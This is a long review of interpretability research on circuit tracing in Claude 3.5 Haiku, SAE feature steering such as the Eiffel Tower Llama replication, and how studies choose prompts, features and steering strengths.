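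## Circuit studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku: chosen prompts and chosen strengths

The steering studies so far mostly change one feature at a time. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that trace how features affect one another while a model responds to a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The second paper is a series of case studies, so its findings depend heavily on which prompts the researchers chose to present.

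### From a prompt to a diagram

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of the MLPs instead of rebuilding the residual stream. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

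To explain one output token on one prompt, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the prompt and record the active features. They hold the attention patterns fixed and add error terms for whatever the transcoder missed, so that the substitute reproduces the model's output exactly.
2. They calculate how much each feature contributes directly to every later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, the contribution of feature s to feature t is its activation times a connection weight, aₛwₛₜ. The result is a graph, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows.
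3. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.
4. They name the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them most, the tokens they promote and their connections in the graph.
5. They group features with similar roles by hand into named clusters, called supernodes, and draw a simplified diagram of the clusters.

The influence in step 3 includes indirect paths. The researchers take the absolute size of each contribution and rescale those entering each node to sum to 1, which gives a matrix A. The total influence of every node on every other is then

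B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers two-step paths, A³ covers three-step paths, and so on.

Which features are grouped together depends on the prompt. When the model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers put all three in one cluster because only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt.

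### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

When the researchers traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found important features on the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features promoted that word at the end of the second line. The researchers called this planning because the model represented possible last words before it wrote the line, and those representations affected the words leading up to the last one.

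They tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" features, which made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit". They also suppressed both words' features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at each token position in turn. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

Two experiments used the carrot couplet, and a third used a random sample of 25 poems. In the third, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. If they tried both words in every poem, that is 35 of 50 lines, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. One of the few lines they printed as successes, "Soft and slow like a timid hare", does not end with the injected word.

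This third experiment is the best evidence that the result extends beyond one couplet, but it does not measure how often Haiku plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, perhaps because the transcoder lacked the right features. An injection could also work through a pathway the model does not normally use, even in a poem where the model would not have planned.

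### How strongly they changed the features

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Setting a feature to zero often did too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original activation. When they injected a feature, they often set it far above its typical activation. They suspect they needed these strengths because each intervention captures only part of the mechanism.

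| Experiment | Strength | Information about other strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing clusters in the acronym prompt | −1 times the original activation | One cluster had little effect at −1 but a visible effect at −5 |
| Replacing "antonym" features with "synonym" features | 6 times their activation on a prompt asking for a synonym | The answer changed at about 4 times in all three languages tested |
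| Replacing "Texas" features in a question about state capitals | Varied | Replacements other than US states needed larger injections |
| Moving the rhyme intervention from token to token | No number given | None |

The synonym experiment is the easiest to assess because the paper gives the strength at which the answer changed. In the rhyme experiment, a reader cannot tell whether the newline would still be the only effective position at half or double the strength. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) points out this omission and tests how much the strength matters in other models.

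Ameisen and colleagues also had to choose which layers to intervene in, and typically used the range that gave the largest effect, so the reported effects are closer to the maximum than to an average. The pattern of effects is better evidence than their size. In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely changed the features for naming a capital. Indiscriminate damage to the model would probably have weakened both.

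However, not every confirmed arrow counts as evidence. If the graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the intervention uses the same fixed connection that produced the arrow. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is whether the later effects, including those on the output, match the graph.

In one addition example, they report both a result that fit their explanation and one that did not. When they suppressed the features for a final 6 on the prompt 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Reporting only the first result would have made their explanation look more precise than it was.

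### Success on about a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They call the published examples success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". This disclosure is unusually direct, but they do not say how many prompts they tried or what counted as satisfying.

The failures were systematic. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it cannot explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In other cases, error terms hid most of the computation. The published cases therefore favour behaviour the method can explain.

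Readers would also need to know how often a convincing graph failed when the researchers intervened on the model. The papers do not give this rate, but Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to run the interventions only after choosing their case studies, and they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results. If they kept to this order, the intervention results could not have influenced which prompts they chose. They did not preregister their hypotheses or use a blinded comparison.

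The papers test some of the other choices more thoroughly than others. Ameisen and colleagues call the pruning threshold arbitrary, but they show one acronym graph at four settings. A threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. Over that range, their score for how much of the graph's influence comes from features rather than error terms fell from 0.87 to 0.58. For the case studies, Lindsey and colleagues added a pruning step in which they marked nodes of interest to keep them in the graph, so a node in one of those graphs might not have survived automatic pruning.

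Grouping features is the step with the weakest check. Ameisen and colleagues call it "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave readers to judge the groups in interactive versions of the graphs. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

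Arithmetic allowed a much better check of feature labels. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. This exposed numerous mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. For instance, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few other subjects allow such a complete test, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labeling errors to be worse for features related to refusal.

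One general test avoids most of these choices because it needs no labels, groups or tuned strengths. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and compared the graph's estimate of its influence on later features with the measured effect. The rank correlation was 0.72, which suggests that the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which. But when the researchers compared the substitute model with the real one more broadly, the two models' responses to the same change diverged increasingly over later layers.

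### What one case can establish

Lindsey and colleagues defend their selection by calling the examples "existence proofs", a defence that also applies to chosen SAE features. It works well for the carrot couplet because the researchers had expected a different mechanism, the graph predicted where an intervention should work, and the intervention changed the rest of the line as well as its last word. A three-in-four failure rate on other prompts does not invalidate that result.

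The defence does not cover claims about frequency. The same paper says that Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally and "often" activates features for words at the end of the next line. Finding such features in about half the poems gives some support to "often", but chosen successes cannot show that multi-step reasoning is routine.

The failures also limit how useful the method is for checking a model for dangerous behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they could easily miss the relevant computation, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

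### Replications with more prompts

Haiku and its transcoder are not public, so outside researchers have had to test the method on other models. In August 2025, researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a joint overview to which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath contributed. It reports that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on small open models and that users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, but it does not give a success rate for those graphs.

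In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, some features chosen using one prompt affected the model's prediction only on very similar prompts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave GPT-2 Small the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features that most influenced the next two digits. It then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts. One selected feature affected the prediction only when the year was 1711, and another only for years from 1706 to 1714. For many features, the highest-activating examples did not match the measured effects. Goodfire hand-picked the features it displayed, so they do not show how common such narrow features are.

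In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested rhyming in five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 985 opening lines. They identified rhyme features with a rule based on each feature's ten highest-activating tokens, rather than selecting them by hand. They then multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and a new rhyme's features by 7, values they found "via manual search". The largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%.

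The steered models also changed the words before the rhyme, but the new words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models carry information about the rhyme forward but do little of the working backwards that Anthropic reported in Haiku. Their results support part of Anthropic's account and suggest the rest may not apply to smaller models.

Jacopin attempted the position experiment on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open transcoders and eight strengths. The most effective strength ranged from 1 to 25 across seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In one combination, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme group raised the largest increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The probability still reached only 0.9%, so the ratio is misleading because the starting value was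 tiny.

Intervening at the newline did not change the rhyme in any of the combinations. The effective position was almost always the last token before the rhyming word. Jacopin then let the models write the whole line, collecting 8,640 lines with and without steering. In one Gemma test, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme was no more likely to change than without steering.

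These tests selected features by the words they promote, which favours features that act immediately and could miss a plan. So Jacopin also ran a test on Gemma that did not use features, with pairs of poems that differed only in the rhyme to be matched. Replacing the model's entire internal state at the newline with the state from the other poem produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement (p = 0.12). Jacopin describes Anthropic's result as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted.

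Size may explain the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained classifiers to predict the rhyme from a model's activations, using 1,200 couplets. In the Gemma-3 family, the classifiers did better at the newline than at the first word of the next line, by 0.11 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest. But a classifier can detect information the model never uses, so this is weaker evidence of planning than a successful intervention.

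Models of similar size can also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets, this feature was usually active on the newline after the first line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active there. Steering at the newline could change the rhyme in Gemma but not in Llama, so testing a single couplet in either model would have been misleading about the other.

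## The Eiffel Tower replication and its search for a working strength

Anthropic took Golden Gate Claude offline after a day without publishing the strength it had used. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) describes an attempt to build an equivalent from a public model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a set of published SAEs. Louapre chose the Eiffel Tower because he lives in Paris. He got the model to talk about the tower, but only within a narrow range of strengths that varied from prompt to prompt.

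### Finding the feature

Louapre searched Neuronpedia's feature labels for the Eiffel Tower and found candidates in every layer that had a published SAE, from layer 3 to layer 27 of 32. He looked in the middle of the model, as Anthropic had, because researchers generally expect the features there to be more abstract. Layer 15 had only one clear candidate, feature 21576. Its top examples came from chat transcripts and all mentioned the tower, with the highest activations, up to 4.77, on the last part of the word "Eiffel".

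This procedure left little room for cherry-picking. Louapre picked the concept because of where he lives, and he didn't steer with many features and then keep the most impressive one.

Arad and colleagues' output score would probably have rejected feature 21576. The tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, according to the logit lens results on Neuronpedia, include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage" but nothing about Paris or towers. The feature could still make the model talk about the Eiffel Tower, so this may be another case where the logit lens gives the wrong list of expected tokens.

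### Two prompts that needed different strengths

Louapre first tried the feature on Neuronpedia's website, adding its direction to the residual stream at various strengths.

| Prompt | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect, perhaps a hint of French food and culture | The model clearly mentions the Eiffel Tower |

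Neither 8 nor 11 worked as a strength for both prompts. If Louapre had shown only the response to the first prompt at 8 and the response to the second at 11, he could have reported two successes and stated both strengths accurately. Readers could not have known that swapping the strengths would have produced two failures.

*AxBench* avoids this problem by using one strength for all the prompts about a concept. This is fairer, but some prompts get too little steering and others too much. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a related steering method, describes the choice of strength as still "largely heuristic". It suggests finding the strength at which the output starts to break down, then searching lower strengths for one that brings in most of the concept with an acceptable loss of quality. It leaves prompt-specific rules for future work.

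### Converting the published multiple

Anthropic's two introductory steering examples used five and ten times the feature's maximum activation. For feature 21576, that would be

5 × 4.77 ≈ 24 and 10 × 4.77 ≈ 48

On Neuronpedia, strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. To see why, it helps to compare the strength with the length of the residual stream. If a feature is inactive and its direction has length 1, clamping it to k times its maximum M adds a vector of length kM. As a fraction of the residual stream's typical length r, the change is

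η = kM / r

Louapre measured r on the opening lines of *Moby Dick* and found that it grew roughly in line with the layer number, reaching about 15 at layer 15. The table also shows the angle by which each strength would turn the residual stream from its original direction. This angle is arctan(η), assuming that the feature's direction is perpendicular to the residual stream.

| Strength | Multiple of the maximum | Fraction of the residual stream's length | Angle |
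|---|---|---|---|
| 4.77 | 1 | 0.32 | 18° |
| 7.5 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 27° |
| 8.5 (best in Louapre's tests) | 1.8 | 0.57 | 30° |
| 24 | 5 | 1.6 | 58° |
| 48 | 10 | 3.2 | 73° |

At ten times the maximum, the added vector would be more than three times as long as everything else in the residual stream. Louapre puts the best strength at about half the residual stream's typical length. Exactly half would be 1.6 times the maximum.

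*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) supports the link between strength and length. Changing the tense and aspect of verbs took strengths of 5 to 25 in a Llama model of the same size, much lower than in a Qwen model whose residual stream vectors were generally longer. In both models, the best strength tended to rise with depth, as did the length of these vectors.

However, the typical length depends on which tokens are averaged. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give a figure of 35 for layer 19 of this same Llama model, where Louapre's rule of thumb would give about 19. They averaged over whole chat prompts, including the formatting tokens at the start. In their Qwen model, the average over prompts was nearly twice the average over the text the model wrote. If their method and Louapre's rule differ by the same ratio at layer 15, the best strength of 8.5 would be about 31%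 of the typical length by their method instead of 57%.

The maximum can be far more misleading when it comes from a special token. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs. They found features whose maximum occurred only on the token that marks the start of a text. One feature for monetary values, at layer 20, reached 156 on that token. If the residual stream's length at that layer is about 20, steering at one times the maximum would add a vector nearly eight times as long. Anyone who uses the maximum as a unit therefore needs to check which token it came from.

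### Why Sonnet might have tolerated more

Claude 3 Sonnet could still write about the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times the feature's maximum, whereas the Llama model rarely coped with more than about four. Louapre says it is unclear why. There are several possible reasons, all untested:

- The bridge feature's maximum may be a smaller fraction of the residual stream's length. In the Llama model, the tower feature's maximum was 32% of the length. For ten times the maximum to be as gentle as Louapre's best strength, the bridge feature's maximum would have to be only about 6% of Sonnet's typical length. Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million features may have divided concepts so finely that each feature contributes little.
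- Sonnet was probably a much larger model, and larger models may tolerate bigger changes.
- The bridge feature may be unusually suitable for steering.
- Golden Gate Claude may have used a lower strength than the example in the paper.

Outsiders cannot check the first reason because Anthropic has not published D, the number of entries in Sonnet's residual stream. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the residual stream activations so that their average squared length equalled D, which makes their typical length about √D.

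The difference between clamping and adding cannot explain the gap. Even if the feature is already at its maximum, clamping it to ten times that value adds nine times the maximum, or about 43 for the tower feature.

### The sweep

To choose a strength systematically, Louapre tried values from 0 to about 14 on 50 prompts, with answers of up to 256 tokens. He used six measures. Three were *AxBench*'s ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, with the open model GPT-OSS as the judge. The other three were cheaper to compute:

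- surprise, meaning how improbable the unsteered model finds each token of the answer on average (its negative log probability)
- the share of three-token sequences that repeat earlier ones
- whether the answer contains the word "eiffel".

Steering had almost no effect below a strength of 5. Between 5 and 10, mentions of the tower increased while fluency and instruction-following fell, most sharply between about 7 and 9. Above 10, the model mentioned the tower less and produced strings such as "E E E E E".

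Louapre chose a strength of 8.5 because it gave the highest harmonic mean of the three ratings, about 0.45. With an ordinary average, the unsteered model would have scored best, because fluent answers that never mention the tower score almost perfectly on two of the three ratings.

Even at this strength, most answers failed. No answer can score between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.45 means at least 55% scored 0.

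The average ratings look better. At 8.5 they were about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for the instruction and 1.0 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of these three averages is

3 ÷ (1/0.75 + 1/1.5 + 1/1.0) = 1.0

This is more than twice the 0.45 that Louapre got by scoring each answer before averaging. Arad and colleagues averaged the ratings first, so the difference gives an idea of how much averaging first can raise a score.

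The best strength is also uncertain because answers to different prompts varied widely. If 40% of the answers scored a little over 1 and the rest scored 0, the standard error of an average over 50 prompts would be about 0.08. With separate prompts for each strength, the average scores at two strengths would have to differ by about 0.2 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The sweep is good evidence that the best range is around 7 to 10, but not that 8.5 is better than 8 or 9.

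### Separate prompts for tuning and evaluation

The highest point on a noisy curve is usually there partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high. Louapre guarded against this by randomly splitting about 800 instructions from the public Alpaca Eval dataset in half. He used the first half only to choose strengths and other settings, and kept the second for the final evaluation.

On the 400 evaluation prompts, steering at a strength of 8.5 had a harmonic mean of 0.44, almost the same as in the sweep, so luck had not inflated the tuned score much. The individual ratings changed more. The concept rating rose to 1.03 and fluency fell to 0.78, possibly because the final answers could be twice as long, which gave the model more room to mention the tower and to repeat itself.

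The separation was not complete, because Louapre seems to have chosen clamping over adding after comparing the two on the evaluation prompts. This probably had little effect on the results, since there were so few options and 400 prompts, but a third set of prompts would have avoided the problem.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) is a much broader test of how well a tuned strength holds up on new data. Raj steered four models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, towards and away from seven behaviours such as sycophancy, using directions calculated from contrasting examples instead of SAE features. For each case, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect while keeping estimated accuracy losses on three benchmarks within a limit, then tested these fixed settings on new questions.

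Across 109 settings, steering shifted the probability of the targeted answers by almost the same average amount on the tuning data (12.5 percentage points) as on new data (12.4). The limits on accuracy loss were less reliable. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of the 24 settings that used any steering passed the tests for both behaviour and accuracy on new data. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Raj notes that cautious error margins may account for some of the failures at the one-point limit. Even so, a strength that only just meets the accuracy limit on the tuning data may well fail to meet it on new prompts.

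### Clamping, extra features and a plain instruction

Louapre then tried clamping the feature to 8.5 instead of adding its direction at that strength. This made the model mention the tower more without harming the other ratings. *AxBench*, by contrast, had found clamping less effective than adding in Gemma models.

Clamping may help by preventing the feature from becoming too strong. Adding 8.5 to a feature already at its maximum of 4.77 brings it to about 13.3, well into the range that produced gibberish in the sweep. But if clamping helped in this way, it should also have improved fluency, and Louapre did not find that it did.

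He suggests instead that clamping may counteract other features that suppress the tower, and mentions answers such as "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." This explanation also has a problem, because SAE activations are never negative, so clamping to 8.5 never adds more of the direction than adding 8.5 does. Clamping could add more only if the feature's strength were measured in a way that allows negative values, such as projecting the residual stream onto the direction.

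Louapre also made the sampling less random and penalised tokens that the model had already used. Together these changes reduced repetition and improved fluency and instruction-following. But they don't change the feature's effect on the residual stream, so some of the improvement comes from better text generation. *AxBench* does not use a repetition penalty because it often doesn't reflect normal use.

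Next, Louapre steered with several features at once. He had found 19 Eiffel Tower features across seven layers and kept the eight in layers 11 to 23. Trying every combination of strengths would have taken too long, so he used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new combination to test based on the results so far. Compared with steering with one feature, steering with two or eight gave slightly more fluent answers but slightly fewer mentions of the tower, and the harmonic mean was only marginally better.

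The features may have been redundant, since those at layers 15 and 19 shared several top examples, or the search may have missed the best combination. Templeton and colleagues suspect that one feature needs a high strength to make up for the absence of related features. If they are right, raising a group of features together should help more than it did here. But their suspicion remains largely untested, because it is about different features that are normally active together, and Louapre's eight features all represented the tower itself in different layers.

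A plain instruction worked much better than any of these attempts at steering. When the system prompt told the unsteered model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response, its harmonic mean was 1.67, compared with 0.44 for basic steering. The instruction had an advantage because it asked for exactly what the judge scored. The judge was also rather literal and sometimes gave no credit for mentioning Paris or a large metal structure, so it might have marked down the striking answer to "Who are you?". Louapre found that the prompted model seemed to mention the tower just to satisfy the instruction rather than work it in naturally, and the ratings may not have captured that difference.

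### What a printed best case would have hidden

Shown alone, the answer to "Who are you?" at strength 8 would have been a convincing figure, suggesting that Golden Gate Claude was easy to reproduce. Readers would not have learned that the same strength had almost no effect on the answer to the business prompt, that most answers failed even at the best strength, or that a plain instruction worked better.

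Anyone can check these results on other prompts, because Hugging Face's *eiffel-tower-llama-demo* includes the steering code, settings and vectors.

One concept in one model cannot show whether half the residual stream's length is a good strength in general. Louapre says that his results are hard to generalise, and Ronge and colleagues' examples suggest that the best fraction varies widely between features. They give strengths as raw coefficients, so Louapre's rule of thumb for the residual stream's length allows a rough conversion, assuming that each direction has length 1:

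| Feature | Layer | Strength | Approximate fraction of the length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 18 | 2 | 0.11 | The model's favourite drink becomes coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 5 | 0.33 | The same |
| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 8 | 0.53 | The drink becomes tea, and the grammar starts to break down |
| Lists | 16 | 15 | 0.94 | An explanation of photosynthesis becomes a labelled list |

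The feature for coffee's effects on health broke down in the same layer and at almost the same strength that worked best for the Eiffel Tower, so applying Louapre's best strength to it would have made it look useless.

Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed and printed one short output per setting, so some of the odd results may be accidents of sampling. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to football at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2, but the switch to football might disappear with another seed. The researchers acknowledge that their examples are not representative and present them as a caution against generalising from successes.

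## Two tests of choosing features and strengths by rule

Louapre had to try many strengths to find one that worked for a single feature. Two papers from autumn 2026 look for rules that could replace such a search. One tries to predict how much steering a feature needs from the SAE's geometry. The other tests whether scores based on activations can identify the features that change a model's output.

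### Why crowded features might need less steering

In *Look Before You Steer*, Muhammad Khan and colleagues steered four models to refuse requests more often. They added α times a feature's direction to the residual stream and measured the refusal rate R on 100 prompts from SALADBench, a benchmark of safety-related requests. The strengths they tried were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. They defined the strength that a feature needs, α\*, as the smallest one that raises refusals by at least 10 percentage points:

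α\* = min { α : R(α) − R(0) ≥ 0.10 }

If no strength up to 20 achieves this, all they know is that α\* is larger than 20.

Their main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and the 50 closest directions in the dictionary. Anyone with the SAE's weights can calculate it without running the model.

Crowded features should need less steering than isolated ones because a push along one direction is also a push along its neighbours. If the cosine between two directions is c, adding αv moves the residual stream by αc along the neighbour. At a strength of 5 and a cosine of 0.2, that is one unit along each neighbour. This extra movement contributes to reaching the threshold if the neighbours also promote refusal, but it could cause side effects if they represent something else.

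Khan and colleagues filtered the features twice before testing this. They first kept the 300 whose frequency of activation was most elevated on safety-related prompts compared with neutral text. They then clamped each one and discarded those that barely changed the next-token probabilities. The second filter is looser than Arad and colleagues' output score because a change counts whether or not it favours the expected tokens. Between 75 and 300 features remained in each experiment. The results therefore apply to features that already seemed relevant to the topic and able to affect the output, and finding those features required running the model.

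### How well crowding predicted the strength

If features with higher neighbour density need less steering, the rank correlation between neighbour density and α\* should be negative. The table shows this correlation with and without the features that never reached the threshold.

| Model and layer | Features tested | Never reached the threshold | Correlation without these | Correlation with these |
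|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger SAE | 100 | 11 | −0.435 | −0.394 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 75 | 2 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
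| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 113 | 15 | about 0 | +0.275 |

The abstract reports the strongest correlation, −0.546, which excludes the features that never reached the threshold. Excluding them makes little difference for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, where there were only two. At layer 22 of the smaller model, including them more than halves the correlation. If isolation makes features hard to steer, these features should be especially isolated, and including them should strengthen the correlation. The correlation weakened instead, which suggests that they were about as isolated as the rest.

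In Qwen, the features that never reached the threshold tended to be more crowded, so a rule that preferred crowded features would have made failure more likely. Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to BatchTopK, the method used to train the SAE. But the Llama SAE was also trained with BatchTopK and showed the expected negative correlation, so BatchTopK cannot be the whole explanation.

Geometry barely predicted the strength itself. In cross-validation, a regression on neighbour density and two related measures explained at most 7% of the variation in log α\*. One reason is that the grid of strengths was coarse. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The measures were better at separating features that needed a strength of 3 or less from those that needed more. Given one of each, they ranked the easier feature first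 61% to 82% of the time. Researchers would still need to try several strengths, but they could start with the features most likely to respond.

The method also failed near the end of the network. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B there was no clear correlation, and at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B almost half the features never reached the threshold. Khan and colleagues say that the norm of the residual stream was about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 as at layer 22, so each coefficient produced a change 2.5 times as large. That makes sense only if their code multiplies the coefficient by the norm, which their formula does not do. Under the formula, a larger norm would make the same change smaller relative to the residual stream. The unit of α\* is therefore unclear, and the values can't be safely reused without checking the code.

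The refusal measure is another weakness. It searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and, in a check, caught only 46 of 80 refusals (57.5% recall). Khan and colleagues argue that these errors probably hid part of the true relationship, which is reasonable if the misses were unrelated to crowding. But if refusals from crowded features tend to be more formulaic than those from isolated ones, the classifier could have created some of the correlation.

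Two checks support the result. The correlations were similar when Khan and colleagues changed the threshold from 10 points to 5, 15 or 20. With the larger SAE, neighbour density also predicted α\* better than a trial run at strength 1 did (−0.435 compared with −0.339).

Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work. Duan measured them in GPT-2-small and found that steering with more crowded features disturbed more features in later layers (rank correlation 0.466). The features that are easiest to steer could therefore be among those with the most side effects. This may not hold generally, because the best predictor of disturbance in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B was how strongly a feature's direction acts on the output tokens, not how crowded the feature is.

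### What activations can reveal about an intervention

The second paper, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), studies scores used to choose features, which rank them by how their activity varies with a model's behaviour. It covers four models and eleven tasks, including naming capitals and adding numbers. For each prompt, Y is the log-probability of the correct answer, adjusted to a common scale within each task. A feature's score is s = v · h, which measures how far the residual stream h at the last token points along the feature's direction v.

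They compared three numbers for each feature:

- The coefficient β is the slope of the best straight line relating Y to s across ordinary prompts, β = cov(s, Y) / var(s).
- The attribution A is the same kind of estimate that Templeton and colleagues used to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Here it is the average of v · ∇Y, where ∇Y is the gradient of Y.
- The steering effect T is the change measured when the feature is pushed a small distance ε in each direction, averaged over prompts: T = [Y(h + εv) − Y(h − εv)] / 2ε.

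The coefficient uses only observations. The attribution also needs a gradient, but no steering.

The coefficient can mislead. For example, suppose a model has an umbrella feature and a rain feature that always activate equally in ordinary text, but the model's score for the word "wet" depends only on the rain feature.

| Prompt (invented) | Umbrella, x₁ | Rain, x₂ | Score for "wet", Y |
|---|---|---|---|
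| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Across these prompts, the umbrella feature predicts the score perfectly, with β = 1. But raising it by one unit on prompt 2 leaves both rain and the score at 1. The umbrella feature's attribution and steering effect are both zero.

More prompts of this kind would not reveal the problem. The table fits Y = x₂, Y = x₁ and Y = 2x₂ − x₁ equally well. Raising the umbrella feature by one unit would change the score by 0, 1 or −1, depending on which formula is true. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if steering moves activations in a direction that does not occur among the differences between ordinary prompts, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This applies to every score calculated from those observations.

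In their experiments, nearly all of each steering vector lay outside the span of the observed differences. This is mostly because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and the differences among eleven prompts span at most ten dimensions, while the models' residual streams have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. A larger and more varied set of prompts could cover more directions and weaken this objection.

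### Where the gap comes from

Their main theorem concerns a gap that can remain even if the prompts cover every direction. Let γ be the average gradient of Y, so that A = v · γ. Let m = cov(h, s) / var(s), which records how much each activation tends to change in ordinary text when the feature's score rises by one. Here h, m and γ include the activations at earlier tokens, and v is zero at those tokens. For steering by a fixed amount, the theorem is

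β − A = (β − m · γ) + (m · γ − v · γ)

The algebra is simple, since it adds and subtracts m · γ, but the two brackets separate two causes of error.

The first bracket reflects curvature, comparing the slope of a line drawn across prompts with the model's local slope at each prompt. If Y = x³ and the only observed values of x are −1 and 1, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the local slope at both points is 3. The bracket is zero if Y is a linear function of the activations.

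The second bracket covers whatever else changes along with the feature. In ordinary text, many activations rise and fall together, but steering changes only one direction. In the umbrella example, m = (1, 1), v = (1, 0) and γ = (0, 1). The first bracket is 1 − 1 = 0 and the second is 1 − 0 = 1, so the entire gap comes from the rain feature.

Removing a feature adds a third term because the size of the change then varies from prompt to prompt. A feature may be most active on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it, and an average over prompts would not show this.

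### Wrong sizes and wrong signs

Guo and colleagues tested the coefficient as a way of choosing features. They used 7,063 prompts to pick the ten features with the largest coefficients for each task, then estimated the coefficients again and steered the features on up to 1,755 other prompts. Each pair in the table is one feature on one task.

| Model | Pairs | Coefficient divided by steering effect (median size) | Opposite signs |
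|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90 | about 130 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | about 270 | 43% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | about 400 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | about 300 | 40% |

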